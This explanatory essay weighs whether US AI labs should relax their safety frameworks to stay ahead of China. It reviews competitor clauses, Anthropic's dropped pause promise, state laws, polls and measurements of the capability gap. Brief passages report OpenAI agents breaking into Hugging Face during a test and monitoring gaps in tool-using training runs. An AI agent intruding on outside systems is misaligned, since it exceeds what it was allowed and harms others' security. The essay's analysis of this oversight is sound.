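# Should US AI Labs Loosen Safety Commitments to Stay Ahead of China?

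## The safety commitments and the argument from competition with China

Since 2023 the leading US developers of artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published commitments to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when they find them. These commitments began as voluntary and largely remain so. Chinese developers have meanwhile narrowed the gap with American ones, and some people in industry and government argue that the United States can no longer be so cautious if it wants to stay ahead.

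The debate tends to conflate three positions. A company might relax its own safety commitments, keep them but fight government rules, or keep them without fighting the rules and refuse to slow down. Someone can hold any one of these without the others, and many arguments offered for the first actually support the second.

### What a safety framework commits a company to

Most of the commitments are in safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will then apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The main part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

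OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help.

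In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI required its strictest isolation for computing jobs involving Astra, so that a compromised job could not by itself reach the internet or other internal networks, and monitored Astra whenever it used tools. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of the threshold and partly because its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

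Thresholds leave a lot to the judgment of the company that wrote them. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, the critic ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for biology did not make clear whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a biological or chemical threat. (The same critic thought the Critical threshold for cyberattacks sounded extremely high, but a model came near it in a little over a year.) A company with that much discretion can loosen its commitments without rewriting them, by interpreting its test results generously.

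Some of these safety commitments are now law. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York adopted its RAISE Act that December. A March 2026 amendment brought the New York law into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning self-regulation into legal duties with penalties.

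That is right about the duty to publish, but much less so about the content. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the bill sets no standards for doing so. A company must follow the framework it has published, but it may rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Outside audits are optional in both states, though a newer Illinois bill makes them compulsory, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, notes.

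In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal obligations and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider set of practices, including those that go beyond what the law requires. Companies in the United States still mostly decide for themselves where to set the thresholds, which safeguards are good enough and when to hold back a model, so these are the commitments they could loosen.

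### DeepSeek and the change in the debate

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. On many tests of mathematics and programming, it came close to OpenAI's best public model of that kind, and DeepSeek had reported strikingly low training costs for the model R1 was built on. R1 was also open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever downloads the weights has the model, and its maker can no longer withdraw it or enforce safeguards on it.

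A week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. President Donald Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said his company would bring some releases forward in response.

The turn away from regulation had already begun when R1 drew attention in Washington. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on the day R1 was released. But R1 made it more plausible that caution would hand the lead to China, because most Americans had never used a Chinese AI system before, and now a Chinese AI app was at the top of the download charts. How close R1 and its successors came to the frontier has to be measured, but R1 affected the politics before those measurements were made.

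### What OpenAI asked the White House for

Two months later, OpenAI made the fullest early statement of the argument by a leading lab. Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, sent a fifteen-page submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan.

Lehane writes that R1's reasoning abilities are "at best on par with several US models", but that it shows the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Lehane calls DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled, and warns that the Chinese Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. In this account, China can marshal data, energy and money quickly because it is authoritarian, and it can press its models on countries that need its infrastructure funds. Lehane attributes China's remaining advantages to democracies' copyright law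 and to the laws of individual American states, which are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

The remedy is a bargain. Companies would work with the federal government, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single office under the Department of Commerce. That office would:

- test models on secure federal premises and help to develop technical standards for safeguarding them;
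- examine foreign models for back doors;
- share classified intelligence about threats with the companies.

In return, the companies would get relief from the 781 AI-related state bills Lehane counts, including protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. This relief would come through preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Preemption would require an act of Congress, as acknowledged in a footnote.

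Lehane's argument has weak spots. The 781 bills covered anything to do with AI, and most state bills never become law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the one safety bill Lehane names, California's SB 1047, six months before the letter. State laws do bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, but so does nearly all domestic regulation. The argument therefore depends on how heavy the burden is, and Lehane offers no estimate. The letter's most dramatic language is about copyright. Lehane writes that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies cannot train on copyrighted material and Chinese ones can.

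Lehane wanted Washington to stop the states from turning promises like OpenAI's into obligations. He did not ask for permission to relax OpenAI's own commitments, and he did not mention the Preparedness Framework. This is weak evidence of restraint, because in March 2025 OpenAI could already change its own policy without anyone's permission. It did so a month later, adding a competitor clause (a passage that makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do).

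In October, Lehane (2025) wrote to the same office again, this time emphasizing electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. Lehane calls this difference the "electron gap" and proposes a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The letter also proposes a narrower version of the earlier bargain over state laws, in which federal law would preempt them for companies that partner with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Lehane now accepts that states can usefully experiment in areas such as child safety.

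In its October letter, OpenAI also asks for the removal of legal obstacles to safety testing. Export rules can require a license before a company shares sensitive biological or chemical information with foreign staff, even for safety work, and testers who check whether a model can produce child abuse material risk prosecution. Again, OpenAI does not ask for its own commitments to be relaxed, and these changes would make them easier to keep. OpenAI did not tell the White House in 2025 that its own safety work would lead to losing the race.

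### The other parties

The Biden administration denied that there was a trade-off between safety and speed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in October 2024 that making AI secure and trustworthy would let the government adopt it faster, because uncertainty makes people cautious. This is plausible for adoption, but it does not show that safety work helps labs build models faster.

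The Trump administration took the opposite line. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with a call to remove red tape and recommends limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. But as CSIS points out, the plan also calls for research on controlling AI and for federal evaluation of national security risks. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House also set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release.

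Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI, called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* and urged American companies to build as fast as they could. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a narrower argument for open-weight models in 2024. He wrote that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights anyway, and would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. A year later, he said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. That view is hard to reconcile with loosening safety commitments, since foreign governments and companies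 have to trust the technology they adopt.

Congress had a similar dispute in mid-2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending bill. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that supporters argued a patchwork of state laws made it harder for US firms to compete with China. By the time of the vote, the Senate version only barred states that regulated AI from a new $500 million infrastructure fund. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis casting the only vote to keep it (Insurance Journal, 2025). The opposition was weaker than the count suggests, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, also voted to remove it after the deal collapsed.

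Preemption came back quickly, in an order Trump signed in December 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* says the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted some federal funds for states that keep them. TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025) quotes Trump's justification that a national framework can ensure the United States "wins the AI race".

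Preempting state law need not mean less regulation, and the 2026 proposals offer more in exchange for it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new obligations on catastrophic risk but let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that pairs preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

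### Is China a pretext?

Critics have long suspected that companies bring up China because it is an effective argument. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued that the industry was using talk of an arms race to fend off regulation. When Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a similar argument against antitrust action, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Since the argument has come up against different kinds of rules, it starts to look like a habitual response to regulation rather than a concern specific to AI.

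Defenders of the argument can reply that it may be true even if it is convenient for the companies. People with no product to sell have made it too. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States. Defenders can also point out that OpenAI supported strict limits on exporting advanced chips to China in its March 2025 letter, which a pretext would not have required, although the limits cost OpenAI little because it buys chips and does not sell them. The charge of pretext is a good reason to ask the companies for evidence, but it does not justify dismissing their argument without examining that evidence.

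### What Americans say they want

Polls mostly find that Americans favor caution on AI, but the wording of the questions matters. In a nationally representative survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition, Gallup asked US adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that means developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Overall, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules. Neither option mentioned China.

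The pollster AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, shortly after leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had resisted it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

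Support weakens when a question mentions the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. All of these poll questions concern government policy or the general pace of development, not whether a company should weaken its own safety framework.

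### The case for loosening

People rarely defend that narrower proposal fully in public, so the case for it has to be assembled from the arguments above. It depends on four premises, all of which must be true. For instance, if China is close but safety work barely slows the labs, loosening the commitments gains nothing.

1. China is close behind the United States in AI, and a Chinese lead would do grave harm.
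2. The safety commitments slow US labs down enough to matter to the outcome.
3. The speed that US labs would gain by loosening outweighs the danger that loosening would add.
4. No cheaper means, such as tighter export controls or better protection of model weights, would keep the lead.

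## Commitments already loosened and the clauses that allow it

Companies use the argument from competition when setting their own policies as well as when lobbying governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have written versions of it into their safety frameworks, and Google cited global competition when it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. The companies hardly mention China in any of this and mostly refer to competitors in general, so a careless American rival could give them the same reason to loosen their commitments as a Chinese one.

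### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause applies if another leading developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Such a model could raise the risk to everyone, OpenAI reasons, and OpenAI's own precautions could then do less to reduce it. OpenAI may respond by lowering the safeguards it requires in the same area, such as biology or cyberattacks, if it meets four conditions:

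- It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

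OpenAI judges most of these conditions itself, and it gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in risk. Whether it meets the last condition depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, almost anything OpenAI does is more protective. The public acknowledgment is the only condition outsiders can easily check.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called the clause a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and named no rival or country. A Chinese open-weight model that could help novices make biological weapons would be an obvious trigger, but so would a careless release by an American company.

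A rival's behavior could also lower OpenAI's standard for safeguards without OpenAI invoking the clause. Before OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model's safeguards are good enough. The group considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to that judgment.

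The clause still appears to be in force, since OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework when it published its separate legal document in May 2026. There is no sign that OpenAI has invoked the clause, which is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, because it would have to announce doing so.

OpenAI did not cite a rival's conduct to justify weaker safeguards for Astra, which it designated on September 1, 2026, as its first model at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). By then, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and had held back a large training run until August 28. It justified the release by Astra's own safeguards. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber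 abilities to a small group of testers.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the letter of its framework, which calls for it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused only the work that did not yet meet its new security controls. On August 18, OpenAI still described the update as forthcoming. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed Astra's level and that the new controls were the required Critical standard.

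If OpenAI used the competitor clause, it would also have to consider its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's official framework under California law. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that bring them down. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but the commitment has no explicit exception for cases where rivals are careless.

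OpenAI gave reasons unrelated to competitors for other changes in the April 2025 revision. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole, but did not think that excused OpenAI.

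Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose) without including this in its list of changes. OpenAI now matches its tests to the access users will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would test if it planned to release a model's weights. This is a defensible way to save effort, but it is a smaller commitment than before.

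### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic loosened a more important promise, and did so more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had been "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If its safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next threshold, the company was supposed to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reports that the company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

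The old promise already had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic kept the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Anthropic therefore had a competitor clause about six months before OpenAI did. Many readers still took its promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

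Before the rewrite, Anthropic's default was strict future safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were careless. Its default is now more modest safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 of July 8, defends this with a collective-action argument. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. The careful company could no longer do safety research or influence the field, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

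When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems with the old policy. The policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out. Washington had meanwhile turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organization RAND, for example, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Of these problems, only the shift in Washington has much to do with China, and Anthropic does not name the country.

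The collective-action argument assumes that Anthropic would lose much of its influence by pausing, that its rivals would not follow, and that it is safer than whoever would overtake it. Every lab can believe the last of these about itself. If the careless rival is American, Congress could require it to be more careful, so the argument is partly one for regulation. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder than it has for stronger rules.

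#### What Anthropic still promises

Some of Anthropic's commitments apply whatever its rivals do. It will keep or improve its current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, though it does not treat those goals as hard commitments. But security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing model weights is now part of what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, rather than a commitment it makes regardless of rivals. Making this safeguard conditional is odd if the main worry is China, although the roadmap includes research toward it.

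An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which competitors' behavior creates further commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. |
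| Competitors have strong safety measures. There is strong evidence that all those with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does. |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything. |

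A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubled in speed, plausibly because AI had automated much of the research.

The table doesn't cover a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the case people usually have in mind when they talk about China. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. But if it decides that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate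 oversight body, must both approve the report.

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It now adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table does not cover. But any company is free to pause, and the old policy was valuable because it appeared to oblige Anthropic to do so.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release will attract much less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would require expensive safeguards.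 They prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep.

Anthropic gives a similar answer, saying it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. Both replies defend Anthropic's candor well, but they don't show that the safeguards it made conditional were unnecessary.

Anthropic had also made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. The accompanying security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic did not mention competition, but said the risk of such misuse came mainly from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and much less from theft by a few employees.

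### Google's weapons pledge and the other frameworks

Google came closest to giving China as a reason for loosening its commitments. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. They said Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

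Their post did not name China, but it is hard to read "democracies should lead" as a reference to any other rival. The pledge limited what Google would sell and to whom, and did not cover how carefully it tests its models. Dropping it may help the US military use Google's AI, but it does not help Google build better models sooner, except perhaps through the extra revenue.

Google's safety framework has mostly grown stricter. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. In April 2026 Google added lower warning levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier. Yet Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also contains the premise of a competitor clause, that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations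 provide similar levels of protection". That passage does not itself permit Google to weaken anything, but it would be easy to cite in defense of doing so. Outsiders might find it hard to object in time, because *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* states that Google plans to involve external parties only "as needed".

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted twelve developers with such policies. The thresholds in Meta's February 2025 framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere would therefore not count, so Meta would not need a separate clause about competitors. In August 2025, xAI instead set fixed numerical limits. For example, its models had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on subjects such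 as biological weapons. These limits do not change when a rival behaves badly, although xAI can still rewrite them.

### Total risk and marginal risk

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's reports both rely on marginal risk, the danger one model adds to what already exists, rather than total risk. An invented example shows how much a company's choice between the two can matter.

Suppose the chance of a severe AI-assisted attack is 1% a year. A rival then releases an open-weight model with no safeguards, and the chance rises to 3%. A second lab has a model of similar ability and wants to release it with weaker safeguards than it had planned. Most people who would misuse it can already download the rival's model, so the lab estimates that its weaker safeguards would add only 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack.

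A lab that has promised not to add to the danger once the total exceeds, say, 2% cannot take this step. If it considers only marginal risk, it may well go ahead, because holding back would still leave the total risk at 3%, and the 0.3 points it would add is small next to the 2 points that the rival added.

Suppose that five labs reason this way. Each adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk, but together they add 1.5 points, three-quarters as much as the reckless rival, and bring the total to 4.5%. (If the risks are independent, the exact total is slightly lower.) The decision also seems to get easier for each successive lab, because the earlier labs have already raised the risk. The first lab increases the existing risk by 10%, from 3% to 3.3%, while the fifth increases it by only about 7%, from 4.2% to 4.5%.

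OpenAI's conditions might not prevent this. All five labs could truthfully claim to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards, and each could decide that 0.3 points was not a meaningful increase. Measuring every addition from the original 1% or capping the labs' combined additions would solve the problem, but a combined cap requires the labs to cooperate or a government to impose it.

The estimate of 0.3 points also assumed that the second model was no more capable than the first. If the second model can help with attacks that the rival's downloadable model cannot, its weaker safeguards might add 2 points instead of 0.3, and the rival's release would be a weak justification for them.

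The marginal-risk argument is that a lab can loosen safeguards when a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help. It is hard to use as a reason for loosening them to stay ahead of China, because a lab that is ahead has the more capable model and cannot also claim that a Chinese model already offers the same help. The argument works better for a lab that is level with its rivals or behind them.

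OpenAI's clause could allow this mistake, because a rival's model might barely reach the High threshold while OpenAI's was close to Critical. A careful assessment of overall risk should reveal the difference. Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead addresses the problem more directly, but it applies only once a model is highly capable.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's April 2025 revision by warning that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI had anticipated this criticism, and says it promised to stay more protective than the rival in order to avoid such a race. OpenAI's case partly supports Tegmark, because a company that always stays a little safer than its most careless competitor can still become much less safe, though more slowly than that competitor.

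### Accusations from former staff

Several people who worked on safety at the labs have accused them of putting speed first. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and promised to do it. Leike was complaining about commercial pressure, which would exist even without Chinese competitors.

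In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported the resignation in its newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for slowing down, provided that others do too. In these replies, Hubinger and Amodei concede much of Coxon's concern about the danger but disagree with him about whether a responsible company can keep building in the meantime.

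David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

The pause in August supports OpenAI's reply, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in. That month, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. Resignations cannot show how typical such gaps are, because satisfied employees rarely leave publicly. But Robinson had inside knowledge of OpenAI's safety reports, and outsiders rely on such reports to judge whether a company has kept its commitments.

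## How close China is and how much safety work slows US labs

A country can lead in AI by having the best public model, the best unreleased model, the most computing power, or the economy and armed forces that use AI the most. Most measurements compare public models, because outsiders can test those. Safety commitments can delay a training run or a release, but they don't affect the supply of chips, and they do little to stop a factory or a ministry from using a model already on sale.

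Delaying a release also distorts the usual comparison between US and Chinese labs, which is based on released models. If a US lab finishes a model in June and tests it until September, China looks closer during those months than it is, because the lab's researchers already have the model and can use it to help build the next one.

### Measurements of the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, on December 3, 2026. It used the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compares models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177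 days behind. China therefore leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the day it is measured. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps on October 23, about 52 days after the Claude model reached that level. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. Headlines written when a Chinese model comes out therefore describe the gap near its smallest. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Raschka puts the gap at 95 days when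 K3's weights came out.

Extrapolating the trend has not worked well either. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis scale, and projected that open models would catch up with closed ones on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) had stayed at just under five months. On December 4, a day after the projected date, K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

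The US government's estimate is larger. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. A model is more likely to solve a task the further its ability exceeds the task's difficulty, and has an even chance when the two are equal. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

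Other estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of tasks models can complete. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested models' hacking skills. *On Kimi K3*, by the commentator thezvi, gives a personal judgment.

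| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open and closed models, on hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 and closed models | Soon after K3's release in July 2026 | At least 4 months, median guess 6 |
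| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | May 2026 | About 8 months |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from how the lag is defined. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that new models arrive in jumps, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Counting from the American model just above it, as Raschka does, gives a shorter lag than counting from the one just below. CAISI compares fitted trend lines instead. But the gap does seem to have narrowed. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025. China's best public models are close behind, but these numbers don't show that the two countries are level.

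### Why the gap can look smaller than it is

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, compared with about eight months in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were private. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

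Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. American labs can do this too, but open models seem to benefit more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

An overall score can also hide a large gap in the abilities that matter most for security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covers two hacking tests. In the first, models had to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while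 the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the second, a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5.

Distillation can make Chinese labs look stronger than they are. A lab distills an American model by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. That model can then do well on similar questions even if the lab lacks the data, methods or computing power to produce the next advance. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably better on benchmarks than in practice. A lab that relies on copying can follow the leader quickly but will find it hard to overtake.

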